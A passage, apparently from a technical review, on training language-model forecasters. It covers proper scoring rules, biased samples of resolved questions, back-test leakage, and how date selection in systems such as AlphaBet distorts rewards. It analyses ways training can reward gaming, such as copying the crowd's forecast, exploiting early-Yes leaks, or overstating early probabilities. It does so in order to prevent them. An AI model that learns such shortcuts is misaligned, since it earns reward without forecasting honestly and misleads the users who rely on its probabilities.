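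*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans. FutureEval is better evidence for near-parity because it removes most of the rewards for diligence. But its windows are too short to show how well a bot maintains a forecast over several months, which is what many users need.

Even FutureEval hasn't removed every advantage unrelated to judgment. On some numeric questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, bot makers submitted distributions with a spike at each possible answer, which people would have had to draw by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format in which the spikes don't help.

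### If the peer score becomes a training reward

If a developer uses GRPO to train a language model with the peer score of a single forecast as the reward, the update is the same as it would be with a log score. The other forecasters' average score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Switching to the older relative score wouldn't change the update either, even though a human who copied the crowd would then score zero.

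The risk that a model learns to copy the crowd depends on whether it can see the crowd's forecast. In the Polymarket experiment by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, a model that saw the market's price and repeated it would have improved its Brier score more than twice as much as training did, without learning to forecast.

Training would then tend to discourage independent estimates until they were good enough to improve on the crowd's. If the crowd's forecast of 40% is correct, answering 70% scores about 19 points less on average than copying it. Answering 50% scores only about 2 points less, so training would discourage small adjustments less strongly. A weak forecaster can honestly repeat the crowd's number, since it may be the best estimate available. But the resulting model would be of little use on questions that have no crowd, and many copies of it in one tournament would make the public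 forecast slow to respond to news.

The developer can prevent this by keeping the crowd's forecast out of the model's prompt, as Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from bots. The developer also needs to check the news articles, because reports on elections and other prominent events often quote betting odds.

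## Learning from questions that have already resolved, from Autocast to FutureWorld

A model can learn inaccurate probabilities even under a proper score if its training questions are a biased sample. Developers usually train on resolved questions, because only those have answers. But a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve Yes months before it could resolve No, so resolved questions tend to include too many Yes answers. A model trained on them will overstate the chance of a Yes. If the questions also include their deadlines, the model may learn to recognize the ones whose answer has to be Yes.

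### A warning about Autocast

The Autocast competition of 2022 asked entrants to build AI systems to forecast the answers to questions from sites such as Metaculus. That September, a participant pointed out that a system could score very well by leaning towards Yes when the forecast date was long before the question's deadline. The organizers scored only a final forecast for each question. If that forecast was due in March and the question asked whether an event would happen before December, the question had probably ended early. Such a question ends early when the event happens, so the answer was probably Yes.

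The organizers replied in the forum of *The Autocast Competition* (Autocast, 2022) that this gave some signal on true-or-false questions, but probably not enough for a high score, and that good models should take it into account. They said most questions could resolve unexpectedly or stay uncertain until they closed.

This is a reasonable answer to another of the participant's complaints, that by the last day or two many questions required little more than looking up known facts. It is a weaker answer to the point about distant deadlines, because leaning towards Yes improves a forecaster's score when a question ends unexpectedly early. The advice to use the signal is also doubtful. It would raise a system's score in the competition without making it better at forecasting, since somebody who asks in March whether an event will happen before December doesn't know whether the question is about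 to end.

### Too many Yes answers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions that each run for one year. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. Half of the questions opened more than a year ago and half opened six months ago. The developer keeps every question that has resolved.

| Questions | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Still open | Share of Yes among resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
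| 500 opened over a year ago | 100 | 400 | 0 | 20% |
| 500 opened six months ago | 50 | 0 | 450 | 100% |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 400 | 450 | 27% |

A model trained on these 550 questions scores best by reporting 27% on all of them if it can't tell the older questions from the newer ones. If it can see the deadlines, it scores best by reporting 20% on the older questions and 100% on the newer ones. The second strategy would do more damage in use, because users ask about deadlines that are still in the future, as the newer questions' deadlines were when the developer collected the questions. The model could therefore be badly wrong on every question users ask.

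The odds formula gives the same 27%. Leaving a question out of the training set is equivalent to giving its score a weight of zero. The training set includes three quarters of the questions that resolve Yes and half of those that resolve No, so the ratio of their average weights is 1.5. Multiplying the honest odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5 gives 3 to 8, or 27%.

A longer history reduces the bias. If a platform opened 1,000 of these questions a year at a steady pace, a collection covering its first two years would be 27% Yes, and one covering its first ten years would be 21% Yes. Developers of language models often can't use a long history, because they need events the model didn't read about in its original training.

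Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrates the effect by simulating 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each. When Lehmann scored the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities appeared too low. They looked accurate only after the last deadline.

The effect also appears in real data. Of 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024, only 35 had deadlines after that date. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 11, 2026. Including those 35 (1.7% of the total) raised the frequency of Yes answers for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record. Lehmann warns that the bias can also make forecasts that are too high look accurate, because the sample contains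 too many Yes answers.

A collection of resolved questions can be unsafe to train on even when its overall share of Yes answers is normal. Suppose the platform has been running for many years, the true rate of Yes answers is 20%, and the developer keeps every question that resolved in the last six months. The collection has 100 Yes and 400 No answers, which matches the true rate, but 75 of the Yes answers come from questions whose deadlines are still ahead. Among the questions whose deadlines have passed, only 25 of 425, or 6%, are Yes, because the others that resolved Yes did so before the six months began and were left out. A model that forecasts from each question's opening day could therefore learn to forecast 100% for the later deadlines and 6% for the earlier ones, when the honest forecast is always 20%.

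### Leaks in back-tests

Researchers often test forecasting models on past events, giving them only information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term logical leakage for cases where the existence of the test reveals the answer. Its analogy is a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveler already knows the answer, it must be Yes, because a No could not be confirmed until 2040.

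The leak can also point to No. In 2021, somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test of resolved questions, a model can infer that the answer is No without knowing anything about her health.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions collected by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 had resolved early and needed no forecasting, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The share was at least 10% in a 2025 data set by Tao and colleagues.

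Given these shares, if a model would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.2 on the leaked questions, recognizing all of them would improve its score on the whole test by about 0.008 with Halawi's questions and 0.02 with Tao's. The Autocast organizers were therefore probably right that the leak alone wouldn't produce a high score. But the full training run by Turtel's team improved the score by only 0.021, so a leak of this size could be mistaken for a substantial gain in forecasting ability.

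Writing new questions from old news articles creates a different bias, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One generated question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so its presence in the data set suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of the questions in that data set were overly specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

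They also trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone, without any news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on the same data set's multiple-choice questions, where guessing among the four options would have given 25%. On Metaculus questions balanced between Yes and No, the same method reached only 55%. The model could hardly have been forecasting events years after its training, so it must have found clues in how the questions were written.

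Other leaks come through search engines and the model's own memory:

- A page with a claimed date of January 2024 mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize awarded that October.
- A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the association dates from the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Even a correctly dated article can leak information if a search engine ranks it highly because of later events.
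- GPT-4o, with an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023, described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15 after the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. They caution that it might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

The order of training questions can also leak answers. If a model learns who won an election and is then trained on a question about the earlier primaries, it already has part of the answer. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model practices only on short horizons, because it has always just learned what happened before each question.

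Paleka and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these flaws inflated any published result. Some of the flaws might raise every model's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. An unchanged ranking is less reassuring for training than for testing, because training reinforces any shortcut that earns a reward.

Researchers still select questions by whether they have resolved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used resolved Metaculus questions with resolution dates from 2019 to 2025, a long enough period to dilute the bias. *WorldReasoner* (2026) is more exposed to the bias because it collected its 345 questions as they resolved, mostly between December 2025 and February 2026, and about half had horizons of more than 90 days. When the questions are long and the collection period is short, questions that ended early can make up a large share of the Yes answers unless researchers also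 check the deadlines.

### Live training in FutureWorld

Live training prevents many of these leaks, because the model makes its forecasts before anybody knows the answers. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way every day. It collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. At 20:00 the model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates each forecast's negative Brier score and updates the model with GRPO.

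Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each model's original and eight daily versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. On a separate benchmark with up to 50 harder questions a day, all three models improved after training and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search. But the models could find prediction markets in their searches, so part of the improvement may come from learning to look up the odds.

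Early-resolution bias has little opportunity to arise because all the questions are due to resolve the next day, so a Yes can arrive at most about a day before a No. But over five days of observation, the system failed to find an answer at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of the questions. It discarded these questions without trying again.

Han and colleagues regret the wasted computing and lost training signal. Discarding questions could also bias the model if one answer is easier to find than the other. Their benchmark includes a question on whether President Trump will visit North Korea by April 30. A system that looked up the answer at 20:30 that day could record a Yes if news reports had confirmed a visit, but it could not yet record a No, because a visit could still happen in the few hours left.

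Suppose the true answer to 20% of the questions is Yes, and the system fails to find 20% of the Yes answers and 40% of the No answers. It would miss 36% of all answers, close to the reported share, and the best probability to report would rise from 20% to 25%. Han and colleagues could check whether the miss rates differ in this way by looking up the missing answers a few days later. They already wait two days for the benchmark, which lets them find more answers.

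Training on past events can have the same problem. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 generated questions with horizons of days to several weeks. The last training forecasts were from January 2025, so all the deadlines had long passed. But another language model determined the answers from news articles, and the team discarded questions that it couldn't resolve with high confidence. News articles usually report an announcement, but there may be no article saying that one wasn't made. If discarding these questions removed more No answers than Yes answers, it would have the same effect as a platform cancelling some of its No questions.

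Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. This suggests that the model learned more than the quirks of its training set, but doesn't rule out a modest bias towards Yes.

In live training, the early-resolution bias would become serious if the questions were longer and the system trained on each answer as soon as it arrived. If it opened 1,000 of the one-year questions each year at a steady pace, it would receive 100 answers in the first twelve months, all of them Yes. After eighteen months the total would be 200 Yes and 400 No, or 33% Yes. The missing No answers would arrive eventually, but only after the model had trained for a year on questions where 100% was always the best report.

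### When later rewards count for less

Reinforcement learning systems often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay. Even if the training data include every answer, this makes an early Yes on a by-date question count for more than a No, because a No can only come at the deadline.

With a weekly discount of 0.98, a score in week 2 counts for 0.98² = 0.96 of its value and a score in week 52 for 0.98⁵² = 0.35. For the event that has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, on a question that otherwise resolves No after 52 weeks, a Yes therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as a No. This turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2.7 to 9, so the best report is 23%. That is much less extreme than the 74% under an open-period average, but still more than twice the honest forecast of 10%. If the training run ended before week 52, a No would never count and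 the best report would be 100%.

People may also discount later rewards. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards have a reason to overstate the chance of an event that can happen early. If they forecast the event's date instead, they have a reason to give one that is too early. To see whether people do this, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 that could resolve early, but only as Yes. They avoided the sampling bias by including only questions that were certain to have resolved by the time they collected the data.

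They then compared how each of 202 forecasters did on the two kinds of question, adjusting for differences in topic. The next table gives the average forecast their model implies for events with the same true frequency.

| How often the events happened | Average forecast, fixed date | Average forecast, early Yes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |

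Metaculus divides scores by the scheduled period, so its averaging rule can't explain the difference. This also weakens the evidence from Good Judgment Open, because the crowd's high early forecasts about the Thai prime minister could have the same cause as the high forecasts on Metaculus, rather than being a response to the open-period average.

Impatience may not be the cause either. For events that happened 70% of the time, forecasters gave odds about 1.6 times as high when an early Yes was possible. If impatience alone explained this, they would have to value a point from a Yes about 60% more than a point from a No, even though half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how soon things will change.

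Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reverses on questions that can end early only as No, where forecasts tend to be too low. They find it implausible that a cognitive bias would depend on a question's wording in this way. But somebody who expects change too soon would give too high a probability that a minister will leave and too low a probability that the minister will stay. Both explanations therefore predict the reversal. An experiment that delayed the points from an early Yes until the deadline could distinguish between the two explanations.

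A developer can avoid the problem more easily than a platform can. Hoga and Lehmann suggest increasing later rewards to cancel the discount, but point out that a platform would need to know how impatient its forecasters are. In training, the developer chooses the discount factor and can set it to 1.

### Prices in long-running markets

Delay also affects prediction markets, where traders pay for a contract now and wait for it to pay out. Suppose a contract pays $1 in a year if an event happens, and a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere believes the chance is 10%. At 12 cents, the contract looks too expensive to the trader, but betting against it would cost 88 cents for an expected 90 cents in a year, a return of only 2.3%. The trader therefore stays out, and the price can remain too high. Betting against the event is worthwhile only if the price is above about 13.5 cents.

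By the same reasoning, the price of an event with a 90% chance can stay too low. Delay therefore pulls prices towards 50%. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger when a market had more than 100 days left. It was also stronger in political markets, where events at those two prices happened 10.9% and 92.8% of the time.

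By-date contracts should behave differently, because a bet on Yes can pay out early while a bet on No pays out only at the deadline. If the event will happen within two weeks or not at all, a trader who thinks it is 90% likely loses almost nothing by waiting for a Yes, so they will pay nearly 90 cents. The downward pull on the prices of likely events almost disappears, but the upward pull on unlikely ones remains. Page and Clemen didn't separate by-date contracts from others, so their results support a pull towards 50% but don't test this pull towards Yes.

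Exchanges can reduce both effects by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi announced a rate of 4.05% a year in October 2024, in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, and has since listed 3.50%. Polymarket has offered 4% on certain markets, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate. In the example, 4% interest would fully compensate the trader for waiting.

It is too early to measure the effect on real long-running markets, so Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated a market with language models as the traders. Extending the horizon from four days to two years added a pricing bias of only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 in an earlier theoretical model. Interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy, mainly because traders put 62% of their wealth into the market with interest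 and 17% without it. Language models may be more willing than people to act on small differences in return, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the bias on real exchanges.

### Repairing the training set

The simplest remedy is to select questions by their scheduled deadline. In the 1,000-question example, the developer would drop the 50 early Yes answers from the newer half and keep the 100 Yes and 400 No from the older half, which restores the 20% rate. Paleka and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule, that researchers should be able to check every possible answer at the time of the test. On Metaculus, this would have removed only 35 of Lehmann's 2,018 questions. The loss is greater when a developer needs recent questions with long horizons.

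The developer must also keep questions that ended early but whose deadlines have since passed. Dropping them would produce the opposite bias, as in the six-month collection, where only 6% of the questions with past deadlines resolved Yes. In general, a selection rule is safe if it depends only on facts known when the model makes its forecast, such as the deadline and whether the question is still open.

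In live training, the developer can hold back early answers until every question in the batch has passed its deadline. Hoga and Lehmann favor a similar rule for people, with a fixed date for all rewards. FutureWorld's software already stores forecasts until their answers arrive, so it could store them for longer. But with one-year questions, the first update would come after a year, and the stored reasoning would come from an outdated version of the model.

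Reweighting is faster but less reliable. In the example, the collection has three quarters of all Yes answers and half of all No answers. Weighting each Yes by 4/3 and each No by 2 gives the equivalent of 200 Yes and 800 No, which is again 20% Yes. However, the newer half still contains only Yes answers, and weighting can't add the missing No answers. A model given the deadlines would still score best by reporting 100% on those questions.

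A better way to use the newer questions is to shorten their time frame. The developer can ask whether each event happened within six months of the opening date. That answer is known for all 1,000 questions, with 100 Yes and 900 No, so the honest probability for six months is 10%. Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts for several dates for the same reason, citing the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California. They gave one probability for the next 30 years, so nobody can evaluate them fairly until 2038. Separate probabilities for each year would have allowed a partial evaluation at any time.

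*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), for example, tests forecasts on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, which have eight standard resolution dates. The researchers scored the 7-, 30- and 90-day forecasts while the five later dates were still pending.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose using later market prices as temporary answers for questions that are still open. In the example, the true probability for each of the 450 open questions has fallen to 11%. Counting each as 11% of a Yes adds 50 to the 50 questions that have already resolved Yes, which gives the correct total of 100 out of 500. But if slow payouts kept the prices at 15%, the newer half would appear to have a Yes rate of 23.5% instead of 20%.

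Lee and colleagues also suggest using a later price when it is close to 0% or 100% and far from the original price. This would bring back the selection bias. A sudden event can push a price from 20% to nearly 100% in a day, while a price that drifts from 20% to 11% over six months has neither moved far nor come close to zero. The developer would again add the early Yes answers and leave out most of the questions that will resolve No.

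## Rewarding forecasts made on several dates in AlphaBet

Most of the models described so far earn a reward for one forecast per question. *AlphaBet*, which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon released in October 2026, trains one model to research and forecast the same event on several dates, and scores each forecast against the outcome. The model does best by reporting honest probabilities if the developer sets the dates in advance and adds up the scores. The reward can favor dishonest ones if the developer instead averages the scores over the dates before the event ended, or chooses the dates with hindsight.

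### How AlphaBet trains and what it gains

AlphaBet starts from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and takes its training events from *Forecast-Dojo*. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, and lets a model search only the news available by a given past date. AlphaBet uses 1,028 of the events, with 3 to 10 forecast dates each, which makes 3,965 event-date tasks. All the dates fall after the release of GLM-4.5-Air, so the model can't have read the outcomes in its original training text.

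On each date, the model searches the archive, reads articles, runs calculations if needed, and gives a probability for every possible outcome. The reward is the forecast's negative Brier score, with deductions for badly formatted answers. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and GRPO compares each attempt only with the others for the same event and date. AlphaBet does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, and neither do Turtel and colleagues.

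Most of the events have more than two possible outcomes, so AlphaBet adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the Brier score defined at the start. The table shows the results for 797 forecasts across 230 later events from Forecast-Dojo, and for 343 questions from another benchmark, FutureX.

| Model | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Most likely answer correct, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, FutureX |
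|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |
| Trained on several dates, without a notebook | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.017 in the last three days before an event closed, 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at seven to fourteen days and 0.072 earlier than that. Ye and colleagues report that the market's prices were still much better, with a Brier score of 0.498 on the same events.

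It is less clear that the benefit comes from revisiting the same event. The single-date model trained on 1,028 different tasks and the multi-date model on 3,965. Both made the same number of attempts per training step, so over the same number of steps the single-date model saw each task almost four times as often. It may have done worse because it ran out of new material. Training on 3,965 different events with one date each would separate the two explanations. On FutureX the difference was only 0.012, and the published error margins don't cover variation between training runs.

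The team also tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at interpreting it. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to models without search tools. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is the skill that a distorted reward would damage.

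The notebook was meant to help the model build on its earlier research. After each forecast, the model wrote down its current estimate, the evidence and any open questions, and it read these notes on the next date. This version did slightly worse than the one that started afresh each time, even though each of its training steps took about 2.3 times as long.

### What the theorem guarantees

AlphaBet's Proposition 1 shows that the sum of the scores is a proper reward. The proof compares the model with an ideal forecaster who, on every date, reports the probability supported by all the news available. The model can miss relevant articles, which creates an information gap, or report a probability that the articles it found don't support, which creates a reporting gap. Maximizing the expected reward is the same as minimizing the sum of the two gaps over all dates.

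Suppose the articles the model has found support a probability of 60%, but it reports 50%. Reading everything would have led it to 70% in half of such cases and to 50% in the other half. Under the ordinary yes-or-no Brier score, the information gap is 0.1² = 0.01 and the reporting gap is also 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.02. A direct calculation gives the same total. The report is 20 points from the ideal forecast half the time and equal to it the other half, so the average squared difference is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02.

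As in the earlier proof for time averages, all the forecasts can be scored against a single outcome. An early forecast of 30% and a later one of 90% can both be correct for the same event if the news changed in between.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The articles must not contain information from after their stated dates, and the model must not know the outcome from another source. Ye and colleagues took 58.6% of their dates from a page's publication time, 28.3% from its last recorded edit and the rest from when a crawler saved it. They also had a language model check the articles for leaked answers.
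- The model must not be able to influence the questions, the forecast dates, the news or the outcomes.
- The score must be strictly proper. The Brier score is, but AlphaBet's alternative log reward treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. A model that believes an outcome has a 0.05% chance therefore does slightly better by reporting 0%.

The theorem also defines the correct probability as the chance of each outcome given the question, the news and the forecast date, including anything the choice of date reveals. If a developer tends to choose early dates for events that will soon happen, a model can learn that being asked on an early date is evidence for Yes. Under the theorem, the resulting forecast would be honest, though it would be wrong for a user who asks on the same date without knowing how long the question will last.

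### Adding the scores up or averaging them

The event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks shows the difference between a sum and a mean. If it doesn't happen then, the question resolves No after 52 weeks. Suppose a model forecasts once a week, reporting *p* for the first two weeks and 0% after that.

If the scores are summed, the two early forecasts count in full whatever the answer is. Their expected total Brier score is 2 × [0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × *p*²], which is lowest at *p* = 10%. Averaging the scores over the weeks the question was open gives an open-period average, so the best report is again 74%.

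| Reward | Expected Brier total or mean for reporting 10% | The same for reporting 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the weeks | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Mean over the weeks | 0.081 | 0.026 |

A developer can produce the same distortion without averaging anything. Forecasting on every date is expensive, so it is tempting to draw one date at random from each question's life and reward only that forecast. If the question was open for *L* dates, each has a chance of 1/*L*, and the expected reward for that question is

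(1/*L*) × [*S*(*p*₁, *y*) + *S*(*p*₂, *y*) + … + *S*(*p*_L, *y*)]

This is the mean over the dates. A single draw is noisier than the mean, but both give any set of reports the same expected reward, so the same reports are best under both. The expected GRPO update is also the same if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Of 1,000 such questions, about 100 resolve Yes and 900 resolve No. The next table shows how many training tasks fall in the first two weeks under three ways of choosing dates.

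| How the developer chooses dates | Early tasks with answer Yes | Early tasks with answer No | Best early report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week until the question ends | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| One random week from the question's actual life | 100 | 35 | 74% |
| One random week from the scheduled 52, dropped if the question has already ended | 4 | 35 | 10% |

In the second row, each forecast gets an ordinary Brier reward. The distortion comes from the choice of dates, so nobody would find it by reading the reward code. The third row avoids the distortion, but only if the developer accepts losing most of the Yes questions. Redrawing each late date until it falls before the question ends would bring the distortion back. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues drew their dates from the scheduled period, so their method avoids the distortion as long as they dropped late draws without replacing them.

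How dates are sampled matters for the same reason. Drawing at random from a list of all event-date pairs weights every date equally, as a sum does. Drawing an event first and then one of its dates weights every event equally, as a mean does.

### Scheduled or actual close?

AlphaBet uses the same forecast dates as Ye and colleagues, who count back from an event's "recorded close". They leave out the last two days and, if *n* days remain, choose about √*n* dates, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10. To spread the dates out, they divide the period into equal blocks and choose one day from each, favoring days with large price movements and a lot of news.

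Neither paper states whether the recorded close is the scheduled date or the date when the market actually closed. Ye and colleagues call the period up to the close the event's "tradeable" lifetime, which suggests the actual date. They also reject any yes-or-no event with more than three consecutive days of thin trading. If the close were the scheduled date, this rule would exclude almost every event that ended more than a few days early, because trading stops once the answer is known.

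The two readings would have opposite effects on by-date questions. If the close is the scheduled date, the filter removes early Yes answers, and a model trained on the rest would learn to report probabilities that are too low. If it is the actual date, questions that end early have their forecast dates packed into a short period. In the 52-week example, a question that resolves Yes has 12 candidate days and gets 3 forecast dates, all of them early. A question that resolves No has 362 candidate days and gets 10 forecast dates, of which an average of only 0.33 fall in the first 12 days. The 1,000 questions would then produce about 300 early tasks with the answer Yes and 300 with the answer No, so the best early report would be 50%.

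Summing the scores is therefore safe only if the choice of dates doesn't depend on when the question ended. The √*n* rule limits how many tasks a long event contributes, but it also spaces the dates further apart on long events, which has a similar but weaker effect to dividing the sum by the event's length.

None of this shows that AlphaBet learned a bias. AlphaBet's forecast dates span only seven months, which would make the effect smaller than in the example, and only 383 of its 1,028 training events are yes-or-no questions. Neither paper reports how many of those are by-date questions. Anyone with the published task data could check which close date was used by comparing each event's last forecast date with the deadline in its text. If by-date events that resolved No have forecast dates near their deadlines but those that resolved Yes don't, the actual close date was used.

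AlphaBet's main version samples event-date pairs in training, so every date has the same weight. The version with a notebook samples whole events and runs through all their dates, with a separate reward for each. Each date's weight then depends on how the software combines the updates, which AlphaBet doesn't specify. The original GRPO averages over the length of each answer. If the software treats a whole event as one long answer and averages over it, each date on a ten-date event would count for less than each date on a three-date event, much as under a mean.

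The single-date version uses one date from each event's list, so every event has equal weight. With actual closing dates, the best early report in the 52-week example would be 77% under this version and 50% under the version that uses all the dates. Part of the advantage of using several dates, which was largest far from the close, could therefore come from a less distorted reward. Training the single-date model on 1,028 pairs drawn at random from all 3,965 would make the comparison fairer.

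Ye and colleagues' main evaluation results give each forecast equal weight, so an event with eight dates counts more than one with three. AlphaBet appears to do the same, since both papers report a score of 0.771 for assigning equal probabilities on the same events. But when Ye and colleagues study how forecasts improve over time, they average within each event and then across events. In that analysis, twelve models with search tools had an average Brier score of 0.670 on the earliest third of the dates and 0.606 on the latest third, while the market improved from 0.597 to 0.438. Averaging by event is reasonable for describing a typical event, but it would be a poor way to choose between versions of a model because it could favor one that overstates early probabilities.

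### Two other ways to choose dates

An older evaluation handled the closing date carefully but then averaged scores by question. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts on up to five dates per question. They spaced the dates at growing intervals between the opening and the close, then dropped any that fell after the question had resolved, which left 86% of the dates on average. They used the close rather than the actual resolution date, though they acknowledged that it was "tempting" to use the latter, which would have given every question the same number of dates.

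For a 364-day question, their formula gives dates at about days 3, 11, 34, 112 and 363. If the event happens after two weeks, only the first two remain. Halawi and colleagues averaged the Brier scores over each question's remaining dates before averaging across questions, so those two forecasts make up the whole score after a Yes and two fifths of it after a No. Their weight is therefore 2.5 times as large after a Yes, which makes 22% the best early report for the 10% event. This is much closer to the honest 10% than 74% is, because the schedule puts many of its dates near the start. Dividing the summed scores by five for every question would have made 10% the best report.

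*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) avoids the incentive in a different way. It tests AI agents on 330 questions in a simulation of early 2026, where they receive each day's news and can revise their forecasts at any time. On the question of who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister, an agent can spread its probability over up to five names. GPT-5.5, the best of the five models tested, gave the correct answer the highest probability on 25% of the questions.

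The agents are prompted to maximize a "time-weighted score", which the paper defines as a mean over the days until the question resolves. On the project's website, Goel and colleagues describe it as a sum over those days. Choosing a mean or a sum doesn't affect the incentive to forecast honestly here, because the agents can see every question's resolution date from the start. The divisor is therefore known in advance, and the weight on each day's forecast is fixed.

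Showing agents the resolution date creates a different problem, because the date may give away information about the answer. Goel and colleagues set each resolution date to the earliest day when public evidence settled the question. If a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, a resolution date well before that deadline would reveal that the answer was Yes. The date reveals much less when the question is who will become prime minister, though an unusually early one might suggest an easy win. The agents' honest forecasts could therefore be somewhat better than those of people who don't know when the question will resolve.

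FutureSim's headline results count each question once, with its final forecast, instead of using the sum or the mean. Each question's score freezes when it resolves, and the results use the scores at the end of the simulation. This method also works only because the agents know the questions' end dates. If they didn't, a forecast made on a by-date question before its last day would be the final one only if the event happened before the next forecast, so the best report would be 100%.

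### Credit for later forecasts

In AlphaBet, the reward for a forecast applies only to the work the model did on that date. This is enough when the model has no notebook, because it then starts afresh on each date and nothing it does today can change its later scores. Adding those scores to today's reward would only make the update noisier.

With a notebook, today's notes can help or harm later forecasts, but the model gets no credit for that effect. AlphaBet therefore calls its update a simplification and leaves a fuller version to future work. The paper suggests that the missing credit could explain why the notebook didn't help. It may not be the whole explanation, because Ye and colleagues gave notebooks to twelve models without any such training, and the Brier score improved for six and got worse for the other six. The clearest benefit was a reduction in cost, with a median of 24% for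 the five proprietary models.

The fuller version would reward each date's work with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Writing good notes would then increase the reward when the notes led to better forecasts. The best possible model would still report honest probabilities on every date, because it could use the notes and correct any outdated numbers in them.

A model that relies too much on its notes could learn something else. AlphaBet requires the estimate in the notebook to agree with the forecast, so the model can't change one without the other. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within 14 days, with every day equally likely, and the model forecasts on days 1 and 8. The honest probabilities are 20% and, if nothing has happened, 11%. If the model always repeats its first number on day 8, that number counts twice unless the event happens in the first week. The best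 number to repeat is

(0.1 + 2 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 1.9 ≈ 16%

If the first forecast were also credited with later scores, training would therefore push it below the honest 20% to compensate for the model's failure to update. As in Ling and Manek's example with the follow-up questions, each score is proper, but the first report affects a later score.

Current models rely too much on earlier forecasts. Goel and colleagues started several agents with the weak initial forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the worst model in their test. Even after three months of news and feedback, none of the agents scored as well as they would have by making no forecasts. Some of them had done much better when they started with their own forecasts.

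A developer could reduce this risk by separating the two rewards, so that later scores affect only how the model writes its notes and each forecast is rewarded only for its own accuracy. The model would also need to be free to write a different number in its notebook from the one it forecasts. The developer should add up the later scores, because averaging them over the remaining dates would again give them more weight when the question ended early.

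## When the training algorithm reweights a proper score

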